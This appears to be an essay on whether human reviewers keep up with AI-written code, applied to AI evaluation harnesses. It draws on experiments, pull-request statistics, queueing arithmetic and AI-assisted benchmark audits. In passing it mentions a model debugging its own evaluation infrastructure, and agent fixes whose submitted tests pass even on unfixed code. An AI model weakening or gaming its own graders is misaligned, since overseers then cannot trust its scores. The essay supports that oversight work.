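His claim about plausibility is the most important and the hardest to test. If he is right, reviewers will miss more faults in AI-written code even when nobody tells them who wrote it. Testing this would require real mistakes by models and by people, matched for difficulty. The recent experiments that compare human and AI labels can't settle the question because they deliberately use the same code under both labels.

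Tests from the same author as the code may add to the false reassurance. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes by coding agents, which are AI systems that write changes and submit them as pull requests. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement the researchers looked for, while 9 had no significant benefit or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the fix also passed on the unfixed code. Some of those tests may have been meant only to confirm that the faster code still gave correct results, but a reviewer could not learn from their passing whether the fix worked.

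A detailed description can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people tend to accept authoritative-looking AI-written descriptions without checking them, but doesn't test this. Reviewers do seem to notice some bad descriptions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gong and others in which agents' pull requests took longer to merge and were less likely to be accepted when the description didn't match the code.

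Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also complain that they have no author to ask what the code was meant to do. A reviewer can ask the model, but its explanation may fit the code without being the reason it was written that way. In a harness, the reason for skipping a malformed value can matter more than the line that skips it, so it may be better to ask the person who requested the change.

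### Experiments that change only the label

In at least three experiments from 2026, reviewers saw the same code with different information about its origin. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) is the most direct test of automation bias. Its 385 participants each reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a suggested revision. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the label credited a person or an AI, and they took into account whether the suggestion was correct.

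Participants accepted incorrect suggestions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect and showed no sign of changing the effect of complexity. The study could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that a team worried about wrong approvals should first make its harness code easier to follow, whoever wrote it.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, ran a larger experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four short pieces of code. One had four planted defects, two had two each, and one had none. A sentence in the accompanying message stated whether the code's author had used AI, and a job title identified the author as a junior or principal engineer.

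The sentence about AI had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. But identical code scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher when the author's job title was given as principal engineer, and the engineers also rated that author as more competent. This could matter in a laboratory where senior staff submit AI-written changes under their own names.

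Butler and colleagues did not report how many of the planted defects the engineers found. After noticing that some engineers left no comments even on faulty code, they began requiring at least one comment partway through the experiment. They also did not directly check whether participants had noticed the sentence about AI. Some clearly had, because 28 of the 238 optional written remarks on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the other code.

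Labelling code as AI-written changed reading time in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking experiment by Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026). They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw these passages with the label, and others saw them without it.

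Participants looked at AI-labelled passages for longer, especially complex ones. The label added about 5 seconds to a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to one 25-line passage. The length of participants' eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. Many participants had said they read AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but apparently they read it the same way and took longer.

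The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues chose not to measure how many of these faults participants found. They cite an earlier study by Chandrika and others in which reviewers who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs, so the extra seconds may have helped. Suspicion may not explain all of the extra time, because the label was highlighted and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and some participants went back and forth between the prompt and the code.

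Of these three experiments, only the one with 385 participants measured whether reviewers made the right decision, and only for a single suggestion. The experiments therefore don't show what share of the faults in a whole pull request reviewers find when they think a model wrote it, or whether that share differs when they think a person wrote it.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that programmers don't automatically defer to code because it is labeled as AI-written. They are weaker evidence about a reviewer at an AI company who has already approved hundreds of a model's fixes and knows a run is waiting on the review. Participants read only a few short pieces of code and had no stake in getting them merged. In the eye-tracking experiment, they had also never used the AI tool that had supposedly written the code.

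Programmers show something like automation bias when the AI does part of the review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, a controlled experiment from 2024, 29 developers did 72 reviews of programs with planted quality problems. Some started from an AI-written review. According to the summary in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), those developers concentrated on the places the AI had flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere, much as the students in the flight task missed what the aid did not announce.

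### What merged pull requests reveal

Observational studies cover far more code than these experiments, but their numbers are harder to interpret. Many of them use AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests from GitHub. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) found that 75.6% of 1,664 merged pull requests by coding agents, drawn from 197 projects, had no revisions between submission and merging. They wanted to predict what reviewers would delete from AI-written code, and did not study how carefully anyone had read the rest.

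Lewis soon gave the figure a different meaning in *AI code lasts longer than human code, new study finds*, writing that three out of four AI-written pull requests pass review without anyone requesting a change, and suggesting that overloaded developers were approving bugs without proper checks. Watanabe and colleagues' data can't establish this, because a request that the submitter ignored would leave no revision, and some of the pull requests may never have been reviewed.

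People's pull requests are often merged unchanged too. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which studied changes made with Claude Code, found that 54.9% of merged agent pull requests and 58.5% of merged human ones had no revisions. The much higher figure in Watanabe and colleagues' sample may be due to its different mix of agents and its restriction to Python projects.

Both samples leave out rejected changes. In the five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* examined, maintainers merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Multiplying those rates by the shares of merges made without revision gives about 31 unrevised merges per 100 agent pull requests and 47 per 100 human ones. The numbers come from different projects, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a high share of merges can be unrevised even when review is strict.

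Speed is equally hard to interpret. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) reports that agents' performance-related code changes are larger than people's (a median of 130.5 changed lines versus 81), yet those that get merged are merged faster. Reviewers may have hurried, or they may have accepted the good changes quickly and left the doubtful ones until someone closed them unmerged.

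What happens after merging could help show whether reviewers accepted code because it was good or because they read it poorly, but the evidence is mixed. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 agent pull requests and a matched set of human ones. Developers later reversed 6.1% of the pull requests written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate. But *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reports that merged bug fixes by agents frequently introduced problems that an automatic code-quality tool could detect.

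Lewis also describes a study from Concordia University in which developers modified AI-written code 15.4% less often than human code. Bug fixes made up 26.3% of the modifications to AI-written code and 23% of those to human code, which Lewis takes as a sign of more hidden bugs. But because AI-written code was modified less often, the overall rate of bug fixes works out almost the same for both. Counts of reversals and bug fixes also leave out faults that nobody noticed.

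Duma and colleagues found that 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular AIDev repositories had no recorded review. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, however, the agents' were reviewed more often (71%, compared with 65% of the people's). Other AI systems wrote many of these reviews, but the study's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

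People left about 43 ordinary review comments per 100 pull requests written by agents, compared with 74 per 100 written by humans. Even these comments include approvals such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed check. This may be an efficient way to get code corrected, or it may mean that people manage the process without examining the result.

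Build code, which controls how software is assembled, resembles a harness's configuration more than most of the code in these studies does. In *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026), developers merged 238 of 387 agent pull requests affecting build code, usually right after the automatic checks passed and often with a simple "LGTM". A harness team that reviewed changes this way could easily approve a memory limit that is too low.

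*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the same person submitted and merged the change in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) finds that reviewers' comments on agents' code are more neutral or positive in tone than those on human code, even though agents more often duplicate existing code. It calls this a possible blind spot. The difference in tone may be because reviewers have less reason to get angry with a machine, but duplication would still be a problem in an evaluation harness, where someone could later fix one copy of a grading function and leave the other wrong.

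### When distrust makes reviewers stricter

Other evidence suggests that people are more suspicious of AI-written code than of human-written code. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests, although they described largely similar ways of checking them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion. The extra rounds could reflect worse code, closer reading or both.

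*Merged, Not Measured* reports that maintainers merged almost all pull requests that another person had approved, 95% of those from agents and 96% of those from people. Without such approval, they merged 12% of the agents' pull requests and 61% of the people's. Much of this gap may come from trusted human contributors who can merge their own work, but the gap still suggests that agents needed someone's approval far more often.

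A lower merge rate does not measure how many faults reviewers caught. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Many rejections come with no explanation. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work finding that most rejected agent pull requests closed without a comment on any line of code, and that common reasons for failure included duplicated work and reviewers abandoning the request.

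Suspicion can also be misplaced. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment in which programmers admitted a bias against "computer-generated" code and called it too complex, although people had written it. A reviewer who rejects more changes of every kind will block more good ones as well as more bad ones. In an evaluation harness, a known bug could remain in the grader because nobody trusts the fix.

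Khojah and colleagues' participants who had more confidence in AI expected few logical errors and concentrated on readability and style, while those with less confidence checked the logic. One test manager trusted AI-written code more than human code and paid little attention to it unless there was time to spare. A reviewer who concentrated on readability and style in a grader would catch an awkward variable name but miss a skipped check.

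Distrust may fade as people get used to AI tools. Butler and colleagues describe a study by Gai and others at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. The penalty did not appear at Microsoft, where 97.8% of participants used AI to write code. Staff at AI companies are probably at least as familiar with these tools, so relying on their suspicion to protect a harness would be unwise.

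### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers which code a model wrote. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Tang and others in which people who knew that code came from an AI searched and verified more while checking and repairing it, though their mental workload also rose. However, the experiment used short fragments of code, and the Microsoft engineers who saw a similar notice did not change their ratings or write more comments. At a company where models write most of the code, nearly every pull request would carry the notice, and reviewers might soon stop paying attention to it.

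Attaching the prompt seems more useful, because it gives reviewers something to compare with the code. Fourteen of Khojah and colleagues' 32 participants used it, some as a list of requirements and others as documentation. One participant noticed a discrepancy and asked the supposed author which version they had intended. A reviewer of an AI-written grader could learn from the prompt that the engineer asked only for the grader to stop crashing, which would explain why it now ignores malformed answers. But the experiment did not measure whether seeing the prompt helped people find more faults.

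Lewis reports that Amazon now requires senior approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. This adds a more experienced reader, but the benefit may be limited, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts and teams are also susceptible to automation bias. The rule could even do harm if later readers check the code less carefully after seeing a senior engineer's approval, as the ratings in the Microsoft experiment suggest they might.

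Spinellis's advice is to "try to be even more vigilant". Parasuraman and Manzey found that such instructions don't prevent automation bias. Many of Khojah and colleagues' participants believed they were reading AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed no such change. A harness team would probably do better to give reviewers a specific task, such as listing every input for which the grader skips a check.

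## Why review capacity falls behind code production

Listing every input for which a grader skips a check takes much longer than skimming the code and approving it. Reviewers have to find that time while coding models produce more and more code for them to read. Review capacity, the amount of code that qualified people can read and understand in a given time, has not grown nearly as fast. The evidence comes from AI companies' entire codebases and from ordinary software teams. None of it is specific to evaluation harnesses, so applying it to them is an inference.

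### How much code the models write

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures come from Anthropic's June article *When AI builds itself*, in which the company cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

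Anthropic's other measures are lower. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, but that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

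The eightfold figure may still be the relevant one for reviewers, because they have to read unnecessary lines as well as useful ones. If engineers spent a tenth of their time on review in 2024, reading eight times as much code at the same speed would take 80% of their time. If they spent a fifth, it would take 160%. *Agentic Code Review* points out that review used to keep pace only because people could read code faster than they could write it.

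Anthropic acknowledges that human code review "has become a new bottleneck". Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, made the same point in a June talk quoted in O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, and said verification and security had become bottlenecks too. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO, describes a similar shift from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Anthropic and Google both sell coding models, so they have some interest in blaming the remaining delays on something else, but neither gains much by admitting that its own reviewers are struggling.

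At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. The company says its engineers direct and review Claude's work, but does not specify how much of each change a person must read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists pull request monitoring among its safeguards. It also notes that Opus 4.6 worked inside the company both with and without human operators.

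Some evaluation code may escape these checks. The 80% figure covers only production code, while Anthropic's leaders have estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of all code, including scripts and experimental code. A short script that reruns crashed attempts or averages scores could easily belong to that wider group. If its author never submits it as a pull request, nobody will review it and it will not add to the review queue.

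### How a review queue grows

Suppose a team can review 4 pull requests a day on average. Call this capacity μ, and call the average number that arrive each day λ. In the simplest standard model, pull requests arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order. Most reviews are short and a few are very long. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from submission to the end of the review is:

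average time in days = 1/(μ − λ)

| Arrivals per day (λ) | Share of capacity in use | Average time | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1 day | 3 |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 days | 9 |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 days | 39 |
| 4 | 100% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

If a team can review 4 changes a day, a 30% increase in arrivals, from 3 to 3.9 a day, makes the average time from submission to completed review ten times as long, because reviewers can't save spare hours from a quiet day for a busy one. At 75% of capacity, the team has enough slack to clear the backlog after a bad day, but at 97.5% it has hardly any, so the next bad day adds to an already long queue. At 4 arrivals a day, the team could in theory just keep up, but it can't recover the hours lost when nothing was waiting, so the queue never clears for good.

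AI-written code can also reduce μ. If pull requests get longer or harder to follow and each takes 10% more time to review, the team's capacity falls from 4 to about 3.64 a day. If 3.6 pull requests arrive each day, the average time rises from 2.5 days to more than 27. Small increases in capacity can have a similarly large effect. A team with 3.9 arrivals a day that raises its capacity from 4 to 4.4 cuts the average time from ten days to two.

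Real teams have several reviewers, review urgent changes first and close some requests unread, so their delays probably won't match these numbers exactly. But delays also rise steeply near full capacity in more realistic models.

A team that can't add review capacity can let changes wait, read each one less carefully, or read less code, either by producing less or by merging some of it unread. Management targets may influence the choice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that has been committed since mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A change waiting for review doesn't count towards such a target until it is merged, even if the reviewer only skims it before approving.

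### Slower reviews at 655 firms

The largest study of how firms respond is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. They used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at early adopters with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. This comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed similarly.

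The August 2026 version of a study of AI coding agents covered 718 firms up to March 2026 and found that the agents increased pull requests by 23%, with no statistically significant rise in finished work. The November revision uses data up to August 2026 from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the new results.

| Measure | Change after adopting coding agents |
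|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Completed work items | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Reported bugs per developer | no significant change |

In the queue example, a 35.7% rise would take arrivals from 3 a day to 4.07, which is more than the team can review. These firms seem to have avoided an ever-growing queue partly by moving people from coding to review. Review labour rose by about as much as lines of code did, so the firms appear to have spent about as much effort reviewing each line as before, on average. Changes also waited longer before a reviewer started on them.

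Woodruff had claimed in an earlier essay that most teams deal with the extra code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now thinks the reviewers are catching poor code and sending it back, so the bottleneck shows that review is working. That would fit the increase in comments and the stable number of bug reports, but there are other possible explanations. For example, some of the extra code may never have reached users, so they could not have found its bugs.

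Woodruff cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports doesn't show how many failures were serious. The paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed mentioned outages caused by AI-written changes, after which the company began requiring senior approval for all such code.

An earlier analysis by the software company Faros AI looks worse. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites the company's 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% larger. Review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%. If the review time is per pull request, it grew less than the size of the average pull request, so these teams may have spent less time reviewing each line. Chen and Stratton's design is better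 suited to isolating the effect of AI, because teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways. Faros AI also sells software for measuring this kind of work.

Public projects also hint at hurried reading. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that pull requests by OpenAI's Codex were closed about ten times faster than human ones, and questions how deeply anyone had reviewed them. But time to closure also depends on how soon someone first looks at the request, so it is a poor measure of careful reading.

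### Why hiring helps less than it seems to

People already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's November data. If firms had assigned reviewers at random, the share would have been 17.2%. Review capacity therefore depends heavily on how many people understand each part of a codebase. A new engineer has to learn the code before adding much capacity, and takes up some of the existing reviewers' time while learning.

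The shift from coding to review could make this worse. Engineers have learned codebases by changing them, and they now spend less time doing so. Reviewing also teaches people about the code, but perhaps not as thoroughly as making a change work. If so, a firm could add hours of review while fewer people understood the code. Chen and Stratton's results don't settle this, since coding agents have not been in use for long.

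Many firms hope that AI will also review the code. In the November data, 79.1% had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. In the developer survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), using AI for review was not correlated with less difficulty keeping up. The tools may still help, because teams with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to adopt them. Besides volume, respondents' reasons for the extra work included lower-quality pull requests and authors who took too little responsibility for their code.

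Firms have a strong incentive to remove the bottleneck. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, but by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Five-year projections of AI's effects deserve little confidence, but executives are likely to notice the difference. Woodruff worries that they will demand faster approvals. Teams can shorten the approval times managers see by making changes easier to understand or by checking less.

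### From more code to more software

Review is only one of the human tasks between writing code and releasing a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares users of AI tools with similar developers, using a sample of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Commits, or saved changes to code, increased with each generation of tools, by a cumulative 40% for autocomplete, 140% for interactive agents and 180% for autonomous agents. But the 180% increase corresponded to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

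Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, producers must use the two in fixed proportions, so more AI adds no output without more human effort. At infinity, either one can fully replace the other. At 0.25, if human effort becomes 10% more expensive relative to AI, producers raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%.

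A simple calculation shows what such a low elasticity implies. Let A be AI's contribution and H the human effort, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration, the standard formula gives:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of AI raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by eight raises output by 26%. Beyond that, even an unlimited amount of AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point unless human effort also increased.

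The elasticity may not stay at 0.25. Quartz (2026) notes that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025 and that developers may release some of the new code months after writing it. AI may also take over more of the later work. The study does not separate code review from other obstacles, such as deciding what is worth releasing.

An evaluation team's closest equivalent to a software release is a score that the laboratory can rely on. A coding model could write twenty graders in an afternoon, but if people still have to check that each one measures the right thing, the number of trustworthy benchmarks will grow much more slowly.

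### What reviewers understand

Chen and Stratton measured time, comments and reported bugs, but not how well reviewers understood the code. LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, asked about this directly in a November survey. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports the answers of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey.

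Forty-five percent of respondents said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 67% said pull requests had grown. More respondents reported slower review cycles (38%) than faster ones (25%). Although 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

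CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, and because it sells AI code review, it benefits from a finding that human reviewers are overloaded. People's reports of their own understanding may also be inaccurate. However, the results are compatible with Chen and Stratton's, because reviewers can spend more hours on code and still understand less of it if there is much more to read and nobody on the team wrote it by hand.

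Reviewing a grader requires checking the details of the code as well as understanding what it is meant to do. The fix for the empty test log had an obvious purpose, but one detail was wrong.

Only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs tracked no code review metrics. Many teams therefore couldn't tell whether their reviewers had started to miss more defects.

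### Whether evaluation code behaves like product code

Unlike the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, a team preparing a model for release often can't let changes wait, because a repair to the harness is of little use once the company has decided to release the model. Anthropic said it let Opus 4.6 debug its own evaluation infrastructure because of time pressure.

Deadlines also make the work arrive in bursts. Suppose the team that can review 4 changes a day receives 8 a day in the five days before a release. By the release, it has a backlog of 20 changes. If arrivals then fall to 3 a day, the backlog will take about another 20 days to clear. The team would probably move a fix for a stalled run to the front of the queue, but whoever reviewed it would be under the most pressure to approve it quickly.

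The finding about bugs is the hardest to apply to evaluation harnesses, because people rarely report faults in them. Even in ordinary products, finding a bug can depend on luck. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, discusses a bug on Claude's website that was discovered through user complaints, and raises the question of how long it would have lasted without them.

Gaps in safety systems can also go unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company document of that name, mentions a gap in Anthropic's safety classifiers that the company did not notice for eleven months. Classifiers are not evaluation code, and the commentary does not attribute the gap to AI-written code. But users have little reason to report a missing filter that lets their requests through, just as a model's wrong answer is unlikely to prompt a complaint when it is marked correct.

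Researchers who read an evaluation's scores, and outsiders who compare them with their own, are most likely to investigate a result that surprises them. If a new model does unexpectedly badly on a coding benchmark, its developers will probably look for a bug in the harness. They may be less inclined to question a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, because it is good news. A grader that wrongly rejects many correct answers could then make a model look safer than it is without anyone checking.

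Very few people may also know a given harness well enough to review it. Perhaps only one or two employees have ever worked on a particular internal benchmark, whereas a popular product has a permanent team. According to the August commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Replacing these tests will require new harnesses, which nobody will know well at first. If a model writes most of the code, people may not learn how it works during development either.

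In other respects, evaluation code may be easier to manage. A harness is usually much smaller than a commercial product, and a team can test it by rerunning it on an older model whose score it knows. A laboratory could also reserve some reviewers for graders, so that changes to graders don't compete with other code for review. If those reviewers can handle 4 changes a day and only 1 arrives, a change spends an average of 8 hours in the simple queue if they work around the clock, or a third of a working day if they don't.

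Reading less code could be more dangerous for an evaluation harness than for a product, because the usual rules for deciding what to skip don't suit a harness. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. He would send changes to payments, access rights, database structures and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area. That list is sensible for a commercial product, but it leaves out tests.

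When the software company Assembled began merging some changes without human review, it started with pull requests that altered only tests. Its *Code review bottlenecks* calls this the "safest possible experiment". A bad test in a product might let a bug through, but it does not directly change what customers use. In a coding benchmark, however, the tests determine the score, so a team that adopted the same rule would stop reviewing its grading code.

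## AI reviewers that search for defects and people who judge the findings

A team with too few reviewers can have a model search its evaluation harness for defects, then have people judge only the suspected defects it flags. Checking a claim about a particular line takes much less time than reading all the code for faults, but the reviewers won't see defects the model missed.

OpenAI tried an early form of this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that it caught more planted defects than contractors paid to review code, but also reported more imaginary defects. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. When they started from CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many defects as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The programs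 were short, whereas a fault in a harness often involves several files.

People built most of the benchmarks that researchers have since audited with AI reviewers, so applying the results to AI-written harnesses is an inference.

### From suspected defect to decision

BenchGuard, which Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, gives a model the task specification, reference solution, grader and environment settings together. The model works through them in six steps:

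1. It works out from the specification what a correct attempt must produce.
2. It traces the reference solution line by line and compares it with the specification.
3. It traces the grader, looking for valid answers that the grader would reject and for checks that don't match the specification.
4. It looks for missing information in the specification, ignoring details that a model could discover during the run, such as a column name in a data file.
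5. It checks the environment for wrong file paths, missing packages and unsuitable limits.
6. It merges findings that a single fix would resolve, separates those that need different fixes, and writes a report.

Each entry in the report includes the relevant code with its file and line number, ratings of the problem's severity and the model's confidence, and a proposed fix. The confidence ratings are not calibrated, so findings rated 0.9 are not necessarily right 90% of the time.

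For the delivery grader, a good entry would quote the `continue` line and include an answer that contains no numbers but still scores 1.0. A reviewer could run the grader on that answer and confirm the defect in a minute.

The reviewer also has to decide how to fix a defect, and the fix can change what the benchmark measures. In one chemistry task, the instructions specified a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structures, but the grader checked for names such as "Foscarnet". Changing either one would remove the contradiction, but a model that can name a drug may not be able to write out its structure. Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve such repairs.

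### Twelve defects in ScienceAgentBench

The chemistry task comes from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject-matter experts had reviewed in several rounds. Tu and colleagues still found 12 defects using BenchGuard, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In another task, the instructions specified `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution used `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. A reviewer would have to compare the instructions with the solution to notice the mismatch.

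The 12 defects show that BenchGuard can find real faults that experts missed. They don't show its recall, the share of all defects it catches, because the list contains only what the audit found. If ScienceAgentBench has 12 defects, the audit caught them all, but if it has 40, the audit caught 30%.

The list is more useful for comparing models. Working from the benchmark's own files, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 of the 12 defects, and the other four models identified 7 each. When GPT-5.4 could also see a program that an agent had written for the task, its total rose from 7 to 10. An attempt at the task can expose an assumption that is hard to notice in the specification.

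The ScienceAgentBench team later released a repaired version of the benchmark. One small Qwen model's score rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, while the score of a further-trained version of that model fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on a different measure. The repairs may therefore have removed false accepts as well as false rejects, though changes this small could also be noise.

### Comparison with experts on BIXBench

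To estimate recall, Tu and colleagues needed a list of defects that someone else had compiled. They used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had reviewed these tasks again and revised 17 of them, and the team divided the revisions into 24 issues.

Five models audited the 50 tasks in under 12 minutes for $14.38. At least one model identified exactly the same problem as the experts for 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%). The best model, Opus 4.6, matched 13. Keeping only the issues that at least three models found would have left 11, so a team that requires several models to agree will miss many real defects.

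The 83.3% figure depends partly on what counts as a match, which a language model decided. When the team substituted two other models, the number of matches fell to 19 with one and 17 with the other. Phylo, a company where several of the paper's authors work, published the expert revisions, although the paper states that the experts worked independently of BenchGuard.

A bigger limitation is that 21 of the 24 issues were missing or ambiguous information in the instructions and the other three were errors in reference solutions, so none was a fault in a grader or an environment. The result is encouraging for reading task specifications, but it doesn't measure how often these models would notice a skipped check or a memory limit that is too low.

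The models also reported problems that the experts had not. All five flagged a reference solution that drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, although the instructions don't mention removing them. The experts may have overlooked this because the removal made scientific sense to whoever wrote the solution. In another task, the grader strips the minus sign from answers, so it could accept a number with the wrong sign. Tu and colleagues call these strong possible inconsistencies because nobody has confirmed them as defects.

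### The cost of false alarms

The five models produced 383 findings on BIXBench, including duplicates, and 272 of them matched none of the experts' issues. An unmatched finding could be a false alarm or a defect that the experts missed. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 themselves:

| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about grading with no demonstrated effect on scores | 112 |
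| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the harness already supplies | 44 |
| Useful clarification that does not affect scores | 44 |
| Strong possible inconsistency | 24 |

The last 24 findings described five distinct problems. Sorting all the findings took less than an hour, or at most about 13 seconds each. That may be enough time to dismiss a familiar complaint, but not to test how a grader handles an unusual answer. No independent reviewer checked the sorting, so the false-alarm rate is unmeasured.

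How many false alarms a team should accept depends on what a missed defect costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the AI reviewer that reads every pull request at OpenAI. In their view, a comment is worth making if this sum is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another half hour. If catching a real bug saves two hours, the comment needs at least a 40% chance of being correct to be worth checking. If the bug would have corrupted a published score and catching it saves 20 hours, a 5% chance is enough.

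OpenAI gave up some recall in its AI reviewer to reduce false alarms, because engineers stop using tools that produce too many. Authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is an imperfect measure of accuracy, since an author can ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong one.

A harness team that uses such a reviewer with its default settings may get too few warnings. OpenAI's reviewer accepts instructions to report more, but if only 5% of its findings are correct, someone has to check about 20 for each real defect. Review capacity is already short, so that person might soon start dismissing findings without reading them.

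### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro (dated 8 July 2026 in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*), people and models judged the same suspected defects. An automatic filter analysed the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task several times. The agents could run tests and read the rest of the codebase, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that nearby code makes clear. A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

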